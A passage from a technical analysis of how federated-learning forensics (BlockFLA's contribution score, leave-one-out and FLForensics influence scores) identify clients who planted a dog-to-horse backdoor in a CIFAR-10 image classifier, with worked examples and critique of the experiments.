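Two corrections from continual learning might help. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of every class score before calculating the importance. If only dog and horse are plausible, this turns a horse probability of 0.99 into 0.01 and raises the factor from 0.0001 to 0.98. In the example above, the 900 dogs on which the backdoor works would then contribute most of the importance. Wiest instead divides out the size of each example's error, so that well-learned and badly learned examples count about equally. This raised accuracy by two percentage points over ordinary EWC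 on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of objects. Reversing the scores seems better suited to late training, when the aim is to find what the working backdoor relies on, but both corrections were designed to prevent forgetting.

### Parameters that work together

The diagonal measures only the effect of changing each parameter alone. In the five-parameter example, its entries for parameters 2 and 4 are 2.5 and 1.0, so if both change by 0.01, the predicted average squared change in the loss is 3.5 × 0.0001, whatever the directions. Raising both leaves the loss on B unchanged and lowers it on A by only 0.01, because the two effects partly cancel, so the actual average squared change is 0.5 × 0.0001. Raising parameter 2 and lowering parameter 4 lowers the loss by 0.03 on A and 0.02 on B, so the average squared change is 6.5 × 0.0001. An attacker's training would make this second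 pair of changes, but the diagonal gives the same prediction for both pairs.

The missing information is in the rest of the matrix. For BlockFLA's model, the full matrix has 1.44 trillion entries and would take almost 6 TB to store. *FedLPA* (2023), a method for combining clients' models in a single round, keeps only the interactions within each layer and stores them as two small matrices per layer. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) reduces the matrix to a single direction for diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. With either approach, the verifier would measure how far a client's update moved the model in the important directions. This would be more informative than a list of parameters, but harder to explain to someone accused because of it.

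### Overlap with ordinary horses

Liu and Chang's formula shows why the backdoor parameters in the final layer are likely to matter for ordinary horses too. Suppose the model gives a marked dog probabilities of 0.6 for horse, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for cat. With "horse" as the label, the factors $(p_k-y_k)^2$ are 0.16 for horse, 0.09 for dog and 0.01 for cat. The factor for horse is always at least as large as any other, because horse's error, $1-p$, is the sum of the other classes' probabilities. So for every feature, the weight connecting it to "horse" is at least as important as the weight connecting it to any other class.

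Some of those features may respond mainly to the plus sign, and their weights are good evidence of an attack. Others may respond to fur or legs, which also appear in pictures of ordinary horses, so honest clients change the weights of those features too.

The attacker's mapping and the honest mapping overlap even more. If the model gives a marked dog probabilities of 0.7 for horse and 0.3 for dog, labelling it a dog instead of a horse reverses the sign of every gradient and makes it 7/3 times as large. Squaring removes the sign, so both labels rank the parameters in the same order. With more pictures and classes the two lists can differ, but a large overlap is likely, which makes Ozdayi and colleagues' step of removing shared parameters more important than it might seem.

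Their comparison removes only the parameters that also help the model classify a marked dog as a dog. To remove parameters that matter for ordinary horses, an investigator could calculate another diagonal on clean horse pictures and drop the parameters that rank high on both lists. But the model already recognises most horses, so a few unusual ones would dominate that diagonal. And if the backdoor works mainly by strengthening the model's general tendency to classify pictures as horses, dropping the shared parameters would discard much of the evidence against the attacker.

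## Scoring and ranking the clients

Once the verifier has the list of backdoor parameters, it can calculate each client's contribution score. The procedure, which Desai and colleagues describe in prose, has six steps.

### The procedure step by step

1. Load the starting weights and calculate the backdoor loss.
2. Take the next round's updates from the log, average them as the server did, and add the result to the model.
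3. Calculate the backdoor loss again. If it hasn't fallen, return to step 2.
4. If it has fallen, use the Fisher diagonal to list the κ backdoor parameters of the new model.
5. For each client in that round, record the L2 norm of its update on those parameters: square the κ changes, add them up and take the square root.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the end of training. Then average each client's recorded norms and sort the clients from highest to lowest.

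The average for client $k$ is its contribution score:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{|R_k|}\sum_{t\in R_k}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in P_t}\left(\Delta^k_{t,i}\right)^2}$$

Here $R_k$ is the set of rounds that count towards the client's average, $P_t$ is the list of backdoor parameters in round $t$, and $\Delta^k_{t,i}$ is the client's change to parameter $i$. BlockFLA counts all parameters on the list equally, regardless of rank, though the verifier could weight the squared changes by importance instead.

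### Why only some rounds count

If the backdoor loss didn't fall in a round, the verifier has no reason to expect that attackers made the largest changes to the backdoor parameters. In BlockFLA's larger test, 10 of the 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 10 clients at random each round, so about a third of the rounds include no attacker. The largest changes in those rounds come from honest clients, and many of them weaken the backdoor. Including these rounds would add noise to the honest clients' averages without helping the verifier identify the attackers.

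The filter makes mistakes in both directions. Honest clients with many horse pictures can make the model more likely to classify any animal as a horse, which lowers the backdoor loss without an attack. Conversely, an attacker may send a harmful update in a round when honest clients outweigh it. The loss then rises, and the verifier discards the attacker's update along with the rest of the round.

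The published rule also sets no minimum for the fall in loss, so a fall of 0.001 counts as much as a fall of 1. Once the model has learned the backdoor, its loss may fluctuate around a low value, and many late rounds would qualify by chance. Requiring a minimum fall, or weighting each round by the size of the fall, would reduce this problem.

### Rounds a client sat out

In BlockFLA's smaller test, all ten clients join every round. In the larger one, each client joins only 20 of the 200 rounds on average, and Desai and colleagues don't explain how they handle the rounds a client misses. The verifier could average over only the falling rounds the client joined, or over all falling rounds, counting a zero for each one the client missed.

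Clients can rank differently depending on whether the rounds they missed are left out of their averages or counted as zero. Suppose the backdoor loss fell in 100 rounds. An attacker took part in eight of them, with an average norm of 1.2, and an honest client took part in 12, with an average of 0.9. The attacker ranks higher, 1.2 to 0.9, if missed rounds are left out. Counting them as zero gives the attacker 0.096 and the honest client 0.108, so the honest client ranks higher.

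In *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021) found large distortions of this kind in a method for rewarding clients that gave them no credit for rounds they missed. They gave two of ten clients identical data, trained for ten rounds with three clients in each, and repeated the experiment 50 times. In 65% of the runs, one of the two clients scored more than twice as high as the other.

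But counting missed rounds as zero helps in an investigation, because attendance is evidence. Suppose the backdoor loss falls in exactly the rounds that include an attacker, which would be about 134 of the 200 rounds in BlockFLA's larger test. An attacker would attend 20 of these rounds on average, and an honest client fewer than 13. Counting missed rounds as zero would therefore raise an attacker's score by nearly 60% relative to an honest client's, even if their updates were equally large. Attendance also varies by chance, though, and two or three of the 90 honest clients would probably attend 20 or more of these rounds.

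Averaging over attended rounds avoids penalising a client for being selected often, but it can leave very little data for some clients. If the loss fell in only 40 rounds, about eight of the 100 clients would have attended at most one of them. One unusually large update could then put an honest client at the top of the ranking. It would be better to report each client's average norm and attendance separately, so that readers don't confuse the two.

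Jia and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by stating that FLForensics adds up a client's scores over the check points it attended, which is equivalent to counting missed rounds as zero. Fan and colleagues instead estimate what a client would have contributed in the rounds it missed, based on similar clients and neighbouring rounds. This may be fair for sharing out rewards, but in an investigation it would blame a client partly for updates it never sent.

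A client's average update norm also depends on when it attended. Updates shrink as the model converges, and Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) write in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* that this makes detection by size less and less effective during training. Suppose honest clients' norms are typically 2.0 early on and 0.4 later, and an attacker's are always 30% larger. An honest client that attended three early rounds and one late one would average 1.6, while an attacker that attended one early round and three late ones would average 1.04. Dividing each norm by the median for its round would correct this, giving the attacker 1.3 and the honest client 1.0.

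### An honest client at the top

In the five-parameter example from the previous section, the backdoor parameters were 2 and 4. Suppose three clients with equal weights send the following updates in one round. Client A is the attacker, and B and C are honest.

| Client | Par. 1 | Par. 2 | Par. 3 | Par. 4 | Par. 5 | Norm of whole update | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (attacker) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
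| B (honest) | 0.3 | −0.66 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.1 |
| C (honest) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.5 |

Looking only at the backdoor parameters helps rule out client C, which has the largest update overall but ranks last because most of its changes are to parameters 1 and 3. However, client B still ranks above the attacker.

B's changes to the backdoor parameters are the attacker's changes reversed and made 10% larger. The attacker raises parameter 2 and lowers parameter 4, which makes the model more likely to classify a marked dog as a horse. B does the opposite, perhaps because it has many ordinary dog pictures. The norm squares every change, which removes its sign, so B appears to contribute most to the backdoor even though its changes help remove it.

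The filter doesn't catch this. The average gradients on the two marked dogs are 0.2, −1.5, 0.1, 1.0 and 0.1. Multiplying each client's changes by these gradients and adding the products gives a rough estimate of how its update alone would affect the backdoor loss: −1.68 for A, +1.95 for B and −0.57 for C. The average is −0.10, so the loss falls and the round counts. If B's update had been 16% larger, the loss would have risen and the verifier would have discarded the round. The filter therefore removes rounds in which honest clients' resistance raises the backdoor loss, but keeps those in which it falls just short of doing so.

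Attackers can exploit scores that ignore direction. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020) describes an attack in which malicious clients reverse the sign of every change in their updates. The updates stay the same size, so a defence that only checks for large ones can fail. Distinguishing A from B requires a signed score, which some later methods use.

### What else makes an update large

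Even when two clients push in the same direction, the size of their updates depends on how they trained. A client that trains for more epochs (passes over its data) takes more steps, and a higher learning rate makes each step longer. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, also analyse momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step into the next. With the usual value of 0.9, steps that keep pointing the same way grow to ten times their original length.

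Honest clients normally use the settings the server sends them. When Lachnit and Karame let each client choose settings at random, the model failed to learn in four of six tests. But honest clients can have very different amounts of data. With the settings of BlockFLA's larger test, a client with 500 pictures takes about 80 steps per round and one with 1,500 takes about 235. The second client's update would be almost three times as large if all the steps pointed the same way, and about 1.7 times as large if their directions were random. A client may therefore score high simply because it has a lot of pictures.

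The contribution score also leaves out the clients' weights in the average. Suppose a round has only two clients, with 100 and 900 pictures, and both have a norm of 1.0 on the backdoor parameters. The first moves the model by 0.1 and the second by 0.9, yet their scores are equal. Multiplying each norm by the client's weight would measure how far that client moved the model, but it would also push honest clients with large datasets even further up the ranking.

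A malicious client can ignore the server's settings. Lachnit and Karame examined 15 published attacks and found that the attackers trained for one to 15 epochs, while honest clients in almost all of the same experiments trained for two. Training for longer tends to make an attacker stand out in the ranking, while lowering the learning rate makes it stand out less. Xu and colleagues describe an attack that caps the size of the update by repeatedly pulling the malicious model back to within a fixed distance of the global one. A smaller update usually contributes less to the backdoor, so the attacker may need more rounds or more clients, but averaging over rounds doesn't show how many small updates a client sent.

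Settings that help a model resist backdoors can make the ranking less reliable. Lachnit and Karame found that increasing honest clients' training from two epochs to 20 lowered the highest backdoor success rate by 13 to 62 percentage points, depending on the attack. One reason is that longer training gives honest clients more influence on the model. It also makes their updates larger, so an attacker that still succeeds may be harder to identify by the size of its update.

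Norm clipping, in which the server shrinks any update whose norm exceeds a limit, can move the attacker to the top of the ranking, depending on the limit. If the server in the example limits every update to a norm of 1.0, A's score stays at about 1.0, B's falls to 0.96 and C's to 0.38. A, the attacker, then ranks first because nearly all of its update is on the backdoor parameters, while some of B's is elsewhere. If the server instead uses the median norm as the limit, as Xu and colleagues do after filtering out suspicious updates, A's and B's updates are unchanged, so B stays first.

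Clipping can also hide an attacker that multiplied its update by ten. Its score would be ten times as high before clipping, which would be strong evidence against it. The log should therefore contain the updates as the clients sent them, and the verifier should clip them only when replaying the training.

### When clients send only signs

When clients send only signs, as in signSGD, the contribution score is useless because every client's norm on κ parameters is √κ. The compressed log described earlier has the same problem. In signSGD with majority voting, the server moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction most clients chose. Park and Lee (2024), in *SignSGD with Federated Defense*, note that this method learns considerably more slowly as the number of malicious participants grows.

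In the example, A, B and C would all score √2, or about 1.41. If missed rounds counted as zero, the scores would differ, but only because the clients took part in different rounds.

The verifier also has to convert the signs back from bits, because BlockFLA's implementation sends a negative sign as 0 and a positive one as 1. Without this conversion, the norm is the square root of the number of backdoor parameters the client raised. A client that raised 640 of them would score 25.3 and one that raised 490 would score 22.1. The higher score isn't evidence of an attack, because the backdoor may need some parameters to fall.

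Desai and colleagues expected detection under signSGD to be difficult but thought that more examples with the trigger would make it feasible. More examples could produce a better list of backdoor parameters, but all clients would still have equal norms on it, so the verifier would need a different score.

The signs still contain some information. Xu and colleagues' defence, AlignIns, takes the parameters each update changes most and measures how often the signs of those changes match the majority of clients. Sign-only updates don't show which parameters changed most, but an investigator could use the list of backdoor parameters instead. In the example, A and C both raise parameter 2 and lower parameter 4, so the majority matches the attacker and B looks unusual. It would be better to compare the signs with the direction that lowers the backdoor loss, which would show that B opposes the backdoor.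 A and C would still tie, although A's changes are twice as large. With 1,000 parameters and many rounds, an attacker might stand out because its signs match the backdoor's direction more consistently than honest clients' signs do.

### Leaving one client out

Another way to score a client is to remove it and see how the model changes. Xie, Su and Mi (2026), in *Beyond Non-IID*, do this within a single round, using only the models the clients have already sent. If $\bar w$ is the averaged model, $w^k$ is client $k$'s model and $p_k$ is its share of the weight, the average without it is

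$$\bar w_{-k} = \frac{\bar w - p_k w^k}{1-p_k}$$

The client's score is the loss of $\bar w_{-k}$ minus the loss of $\bar w$. Xie and colleagues measure the loss on a small dataset that represents the task they care about. A verifier could use the poisoned validation set. A positive score would then mean that the backdoor was weaker without the client.

In the example, the three clients together lower the backdoor loss by about 0.10. Without A, the average of B and C would raise it by 0.69, so A's leave-one-out score is 0.79. The same calculation gives C a score of 0.24 and B a score of −1.03. A, the attacker, now ranks first, and B, which opposed the backdoor, ranks last.

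C's positive score doesn't mean it attacked. When the loss changes roughly in proportion to the update, the score compares a client with the average for its round. If the clients have equal weights, the scores add up to about zero, as they do here, so some clients will have positive scores even in a round with no attacker. The verifier would need to combine scores from many rounds and decide how to treat rounds a client missed.

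Xie and colleagues used their scores to choose helpful clients, not to find attackers. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, their method was more than 24 percentage points more accurate on the target task than FedAvg with random selection. Ten examples were too few to score clients reliably, but 50 worked almost as well as 2,000. A backdoor investigation might therefore need relatively few marked dogs, although measuring a backdoor is a different task.

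BlockFLA already does a version of this calculation. After each round, it leaves out one client at a time, averages the other clients' updates, and stores the test results in the omitted client's log. The verifier could measure the backdoor by repeating the test with marked dogs. For BlockFLA's larger experiment, this would mean evaluating ten extra models per round, or 2,000 in total, without retraining.

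Leave-one-out scores can miss attackers who work together. Suppose two attackers join the same round and either one's update is enough to make the backdoor work. Removing one of them changes almost nothing, so both score close to zero. The contribution score avoids this problem because it measures each update separately.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, addresses this by averaging a client's effect over all possible groups of the other clients. It would give each of the two attackers half the credit. *Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2024) treats the Shapley value and leave-one-out as the standard baselines. Ten clients in a round can form 1,024 possible groups, so an exact calculation for 200 rounds would require testing about 200,000 models.

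A one-round test also ignores later effects. Without the attacker, the other clients would have started the next round from a different model and sent different updates. The log contains only the updates they actually sent, so an exact answer would require repeating the whole training once for each client, with that client left out. *Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation for Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) tried leave-one-out with retraining and found that it did poorly at separating valuable clients from less valuable ones, because removing the clients it ranked highest had much the same effect on accuracy as removing those it ranked lowest.

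*Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning* (Xue, Niu et al., 2020) estimates the later effects without retraining. The method starts with the one-round change and uses the curvature of the clients' losses to predict how that change carries over into later rounds. For neural networks, the error can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, so the method leaves out the carried-over effect in layers where the estimate becomes unstable. In the paper's hardest test, the correlation between the estimated and true effects on the loss was 0.62. A correlation of this size could help an investigator decide which clients to examine more closely, but it would leave considerable doubt about any one of them.

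## How the ranking performed with more attackers and uneven data

Desai and colleagues tested the ranking on four simulated training runs, all with CIFAR-10, the dog-to-horse backdoor and the same network. Two runs had ten clients and two had 100. In each pair, one run used IID data and the other used a Dirichlet split with a concentration of 0.5.

| Setting | Small runs | Large runs |
|---|---|---|
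| Clients | 10 | 100 |
| Attackers | 1 | 10 |
| Clients per round | 10 | 10 |
| Rounds | 100 | 200 |
| Local epochs | 2 | 5 |
| Batch size | 256 | 32 |
| Backdoor parameters, κ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the small IID run, the attacker scored far higher than the other nine clients. In the small non-IID run, the attacker again ranked first, with a contribution score of 0.78, narrowly ahead of two honest clients at 0.67 and 0.65. In the large IID run, the ten attackers took the first ten places. In the large non-IID run, four of the top five clients were attackers, and the next five were all honest. Desai and colleagues count the first three runs as perfect detection.

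### Four attackers out of ten

If the verifier in the large non-IID run correctly assumes ten attackers and accuses the top ten clients, four accusations are right and six are wrong, so precision and recall are both 40%. Accusing only the top five raises precision to 80% but still misses the same six attackers. To catch all ten, the verifier would have to accuse at least 16 clients, because those six rank below the top ten.

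| Clients accused | Attackers caught | Honest clients accused | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% | 40% |
| 16 (best case) | 10 | 6 | 62.5% | 100% |

This is still far better than chance. In a random order, the top ten would include one attacker on average, and four or more less than 1% of the time. The top five would include four or more attackers only about once in 3,900 tries. The scores therefore contained information about who had attacked, but they were a poor basis for fining ten clients.

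The small runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because a random ranking of ten clients with one attacker would put the attacker first one time in ten.

Desai and colleagues also don't report where the ranking placed the six attackers it missed, so it is unclear how badly it did on them. If they came 11th to 16th, a randomly chosen attacker would outrank a randomly chosen honest client about 96% of the time. If they came last, the figure would be about 40%, which is worse than chance.

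### Fewer appearances and more rivals

Desai and colleagues suspect that the large non-IID run went badly because clients' contributions vary more in larger runs with less even data. Size alone accounts for some of this extra variation.

A client in the large runs takes part in about 20 rounds (usually between 12 and 28), compared with all 100 in the small runs. If the backdoor loss falls in the same proportion of rounds in both, each client's score in the large runs averages a fifth as many norms, so its random error is √5, or about 2.2, times as large.

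There are also 90 honest clients instead of nine, so one of them is more likely to score high by luck. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of nine is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 90 is about 2.5 above it. Together, the two effects make the largest error among honest clients about 3.7 times as large in a large run as in a small one.

The number of attackers also varies from round to round in the large runs. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, point out that when the server samples clients at random, the number of attackers in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution, the same one that describes drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back. For the large runs it gives these averages:

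| Attackers in the round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of rounds | 66 | 82 | 40 | 12 |

If the backdoor loss falls in any of the 66 rounds without an attacker, those rounds only add noise to the scores. The small runs have no such rounds.

But the large IID run had the same thin sampling and the same number of honest clients, and the ten attackers still ranked highest, so thin sampling alone can't explain the failure. Uneven data create lasting differences between clients, such as how many horse pictures each one has, and averaging over more rounds doesn't remove them.

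### How many dogs the attackers had

Uneven data affect the attackers too, because they make their poisoned examples from their own dog pictures. In the large IID run, each client had about 50 dog pictures. With a concentration of 0.5, the average is still 50, but the median client has about 23, and roughly a quarter of clients have fewer than five. Among ten attackers, the four with the most dog pictures would on average hold more than 80% of the group's total.

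An attacker with three marked dog images trains very little on the backdoor, so its updates would look much like an honest client's. This could explain why four attackers ranked near the top while the other six were mixed in with the honest clients. It is only a guess, because Desai and colleagues don't report how many dog images each attacker had. If it is right, the ranking identified the attackers who did most of the damage. But the other six also tried to plant the backdoor, and six honest clients would have paid fines in their place.

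The small non-IID run has the same problem. Its only attacker would have had 500 dog images with IID data but could easily have had fewer than 50 under the Dirichlet split. The attacker's lead of 0.78 to 0.67 comes from a single random split, and another split might have ranked it second or lower.

### What the four runs leave mixed together

The comparison between IID and non-IID data is the cleanest available, because Desai and colleagues kept the other settings the same at each size. But the Dirichlet split changes the size of clients' datasets as well as their mix of classes, and Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) show in *Decoding FL Defenses* that the sizes vary widely. In the large non-IID run, clients would have 500 pictures on average, with a standard deviation of about 220. Larger datasets tend to produce larger updates, so some honest clients may have ranked high only because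 they had more data.

Comparing the small runs with the large ones is much harder because they differ in number of clients, proportion of clients sampled, number of rounds, local epochs, batch size and amount of data per client, any of which could affect the ranking. For example, a client in the small IID run takes about 40 training steps per round on 5,000 pictures, while one in the large IID run takes about 80 steps on 500 pictures.

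The number of attackers rose from one to ten, but their share stayed at 10%, so the four runs don't show what happens when attackers are rarer or more common. It isn't obvious which would be harder for the verifier. With a higher share of attackers, fewer rounds are free of them, and the backdoor loss falls more consistently. But once the model has learned the backdoor, each attacker has less reason to change the backdoor parameters and may stand out less.

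The attackers' share of clients affects how well the backdoor works. In an experiment with digits handwritten by 3,383 people, Sun and colleagues found that attacks became less successful when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) compared one attacker with four among 100 clients, using a concentration of 0.5, ten clients per round and 200 rounds. This setting is close to BlockFLA's large non-IID run. In their main experiment, on three image datasets, the extra attackers raised the backdoor's success rate in every repetition. The average increase ranged from 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points, depending on the setting.

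Lian and colleagues ran this comparison because earlier researchers had changed both the number of attackers and the trigger each one used. Those researchers compared several attackers, each using a different piece of a trigger, with a single attacker using the whole trigger. They credited the stronger backdoor to splitting the trigger, but most of the gain came from having more attackers. Someone who credited the difference between BlockFLA's small and large runs to the number of clients could make the same kind of mistake.

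Jia and colleagues varied the settings one at a time when they tested FLForensics. With 100 clients, it missed no attackers when 10 or 20 were malicious, one when 30 were, and two when 40 were, and it never flagged an honest client. Sampling only 10% of the clients in each round didn't make it less accurate. But in that test they trained for 1,500 rounds and kept the updates from every round, so each client appeared about 150 times, compared with 20 in BlockFLA's large runs. FLForensics also uses a signed score, so its results don't carry over to a ranking by norm.

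### One run of each kind

Desai and colleagues report only one result for each setting, which can be misleading. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, tested defences for federated systems that detect network intrusions. With three random seeds (three repetitions with different random choices), one defence appeared to have a large and statistically significant advantage on one dataset, but the advantage was no longer significant with six seeds.

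Their results also show that more even data don't always make a defender's job easier. They tested a defence called RepGuard at Dirichlet concentrations of 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 10, from very uneven to nearly even. The backdoor succeeded 48%, 64%, 58% and 94% of the time, so the defence did best on the most uneven data. *MARS* (2025) likewise reports that FLDetector did worse on IID data against one attack. Two settings, IID and a concentration of 0.5, are too few to show how the performance of BlockFLA's ranking depends on unevenness.

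Desai and colleagues also don't report how well the backdoor worked in any of the four runs, a more basic gap that makes the large non-IID result hard to interpret. When Jia and colleagues used a trigger of only 2×2 pixels, the backdoor almost never worked, and FLForensics missed all 20 attackers and wrongly flagged ten of the 80 honest clients. If the backdoor in BlockFLA's worst run was similarly weak, the poor ranking would be less worrying, because an investigation would be unlikely. If the backdoor worked well, six attackers carried out a successful attack without being identified.

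The paper also doesn't compare the contribution score with any simpler method. An attacker that trains on mislabelled dogs may well send a larger update overall, so ranking clients by the norm of the whole update might have worked just as well. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether picking out 1,000 backdoor parameters helped.

All four runs used the same dataset and trigger, and attackers who made no effort to hide. Such limited tests are common. In a survey of 50 papers on federated defences, Khan and colleagues found that about half used IID data and about 40% used simple attacks. They also showed that a defence that works on one dataset can fail on another. With slightly noisy data, FLDetector caught every attacker on two simple image collections and none on FEMNIST, a collection of characters handwritten by thousands of people.

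### A test that would separate the causes

A better test would vary the number of clients, the share of attackers and the unevenness of the data independently. For example, it could use 50 or 100 clients, make 4%, 10% or 30% of them malicious, and split the data evenly or with a concentration of 0.5 or 0.1. All 18 combinations are worth testing, because BlockFLA's results suggest that more clients and uneven data do more harm together than either does alone.

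Other settings should stay fixed as far as possible. Each client could have 500 pictures on average, take part in 10% of 200 rounds, and train for the same number of epochs with the same batch size. With 50 clients, only five would take part in each round, which doubles each one's weight in the average. A few extra runs with ten of the 50 clients in each of 100 rounds would test whether this matters while keeping each client's number of appearances at 20. Another set of runs could give every client exactly 500 pictures but uneven mixes of classes, to separate the effect of the mix from that of dataset size.

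Each combination needs repeating with a new random data split, choice of attackers, sampling order and set of starting weights. Lian and colleagues used five repetitions and note that even if all five results are in the same direction, the p-value is 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With six, it would be about 0.03. Estimating how often the method works takes more repetitions. If the attackers take all the top places in five runs out of five, the true success rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. With 20 out of 20, the lower limit is 86%. Twenty repetitions of 18 combinations would take 360 runs. This is realistic, since Lian and colleagues carried out 875 and the benchmark by Dao and colleagues could supply the attacks and datasets.

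The most important addition is a control with no attack. For each repetition, the researchers would train the same clients on the same data in the same order, but with every client honest. They would then rank the clients using marked dogs, as if there had been an attack. The loss on marked dogs would still fall in some rounds, so one client would still rank first. With two sizes, three splits and 20 repetitions, this adds 120 runs.

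Repeating the all-honest control at the size of the small non-IID run would make that run's narrow result, a lead of 0.11 for the attacker, much easier to interpret. The lead would be weak evidence of an attack if the top client led by at least that much in 30 out of 100 all-honest runs, but strong evidence if this happened in only one. Pairing the runs would also show where each attacker would have ranked had it been honest. A client that comes first in both versions probably owes its place to its data.

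The verifier can calculate other rankings from the same logs without retraining. These should include rankings by the norm of the whole update, the norm on 1,000 randomly chosen parameters, and the number of rounds each client attended. The contribution score is useful only if it identifies attackers better than all three.

Researchers should choose κ, and any minimum fall in the backdoor loss, on runs they don't use for the final results. Otherwise they could easily pick a κ that happens to put the known attackers on top. *SoK* sets one seed aside for tuning, and *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) fixes its detection threshold on separate development runs.

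For each run, the published results should list each attacker's rank, how many rounds it joined, and how many marked dog images it trained on. Readers could then tell whether the method misses attackers at random or mainly those who contributed little. The results should also include the backdoor's success rate throughout training. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) argues against judging security by a single figure from the end of training, since attacks can be unstable over time. After the basic runs, the researchers could repeat the most informative combinations with other triggers, and with attackers who know how the ranking works and try to keep their changes to the likely backdoor parameters small.

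## Telling attackers from honest clients rich in the target class

Six honest clients ranked in the top ten in BlockFLA's large non-IID run. Desai and colleagues don't report what data these clients held, but they may well have held many horse pictures. Jia and colleagues designed FLForensics with this problem in mind. It replaces the contribution score with a signed one and adds a second score to separate attackers from honest clients who hold a lot of target-class data.

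### How honest training can help a backdoor

Suppose the model gives a marked dog a score of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "horse", and the other classes have negligible probability. The probability of "horse" is then 27%. An honest client whose pictures are mostly horses can lower its own loss by raising the horse score on every picture. If it raises the score by 1.5, the probability of "horse" on the marked dog becomes 62%. The client's local model now classifies the marked dog as a horse, as the attacker wants, although the client's data contains no plus signs.

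Jia and colleagues divide honest clients into those with a large share of target-class examples, here called target-rich clients, and the rest. When they scored each client by its influence on one misclassified input, they couldn't tell the target-rich clients from the attackers. The other honest clients scored lower.

Defences that work during training also wrongly flag many honest clients when data are uneven. In *FedSurrogate*'s tests, the paper's own method wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of honest clients, while the defence closest to it in effectiveness flagged 31–32%. Even a 10% rate would mean wrongly flagging nine of BlockFLA's 90 honest clients.

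### From the loss to an influence score

FLForensics starts from a single misclassified input $x$, such as one marked dog that the model classified as a horse. The investigator doesn't need to know which part of the picture is the trigger. Let $\ell(w)$ be the model's loss on $x$ with the target class as its label. If a round changes the model only slightly, the first-order Taylor expansion gives the new loss approximately:

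$$\ell(w_{t+1}) \approx \ell(w_t) + \nabla\ell(w_t)^\top (w_{t+1}-w_t)$$

The last term multiplies each parameter's gradient by its change and adds up the products. Summing over all $T$ rounds cancels the intermediate losses and leaves the total fall:

$$\ell(w_0)-\ell(w_T) \approx -\sum_{t}\nabla\ell(w_t)^\top (w_{t+1}-w_t)$$

In federated averaging, the change in each round is a weighted average of the clients' updates, so the sum splits into one part per client. Jia and colleagues simplify this by leaving out the weights and treating each client's update as if the server had applied it alone. The influence score of client $k$ is then

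$$u_k = -\sum_{t\in C,\;k\in S_t} \eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t)^\top\Delta_t^k$$

where $C$ is the set of check points (the rounds the server saved), $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the server's learning rate. A positive score means that the client's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

In the five-parameter example, the estimated changes in the backdoor loss were −1.68 for client A, +1.95 for B and −0.57 for C. Reversing the signs gives influence scores of 1.68, −1.95 and 0.57. B, the honest client with the highest contribution score, ranks last by influence.

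Unlike the contribution score, the influence score accounts for the direction of each change and how strongly it affects the loss. It uses every parameter, so the investigator doesn't have to choose κ. A large change to a parameter that doesn't affect the loss on the input adds nothing to the score.

It also gives more weight to rounds in which the model was still learning the backdoor, because gradients shrink once the backdoor works. This has some of the effect of BlockFLA's filter without discarding whole rounds. But an attacker who joined late and only maintained an established backdoor would get little blame.

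There is good reason to expect attackers to score high. *UTrace* (2024), which traces poisoned data to users in private collaborative learning, argues that poisoned examples can change the model's answer on the attacked input only if their gradients align with the direction that lowers the loss on that input. The same reasoning applies to the updates that clients compute from such examples. But a client with a high score isn't necessarily an attacker, since an honest client's horse pictures can produce aligned gradients too.

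In their experiments, Jia and colleagues scaled every update to a norm of 1 before scoring it. After scaling, many of the factors that made honest updates large, such as bigger datasets and more training steps, no longer affect the score. An attacker also can't change its score simply by multiplying its update by a constant. FLForensics made no mistakes on CIFAR-10 when attackers used multipliers from 0.5 to 40. The drawback is that the score then measures how well an update points towards the backdoor and ignores its size, even though a client that sent a ten times larger update in the same direction did more damage.

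### Testing the same updates on another input

To recognise target-rich clients, the investigator repeats the calculation with an input $x'$ that doesn't activate the backdoor, again using the target class as its label. This gives each client a comparison score:

$$v_k = -\sum_{t\in C,\;k\in S_t} \eta_t\,\nabla\ell'(w_t)^\top\Delta_t^k$$

Here $\ell'$ is the loss on $x'$. An honest client with many horse pictures makes the model more likely to answer "horse" on both inputs, so both of its scores are high. An attacker mainly trains the model to answer "horse" when the trigger is present, so the attacker's influence score is high and its comparison score is low. Other honest clients score low on both.

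The comparison input can be a real horse picture, but Jia and colleagues usually used an image of random pixels labelled "horse". Even though it shows no horse, such an image can reveal a general tendency to answer "horse", and the server can generate one without validation data. Real inputs worked about equally well. On a collection of tweets, using them instead of random ones reduced the number of honest clients accused from two to one under one attack and from three to one under another, but on CIFAR-10 it added one false accusation.

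In the five-parameter example, suppose the gradient on the comparison input is (−0.5, −0.2, −0.6, 0.1, 0). Parameters 1 and 3 matter most here, and client C raised both a lot.

| Client | Contribution score | Influence score | Comparison score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
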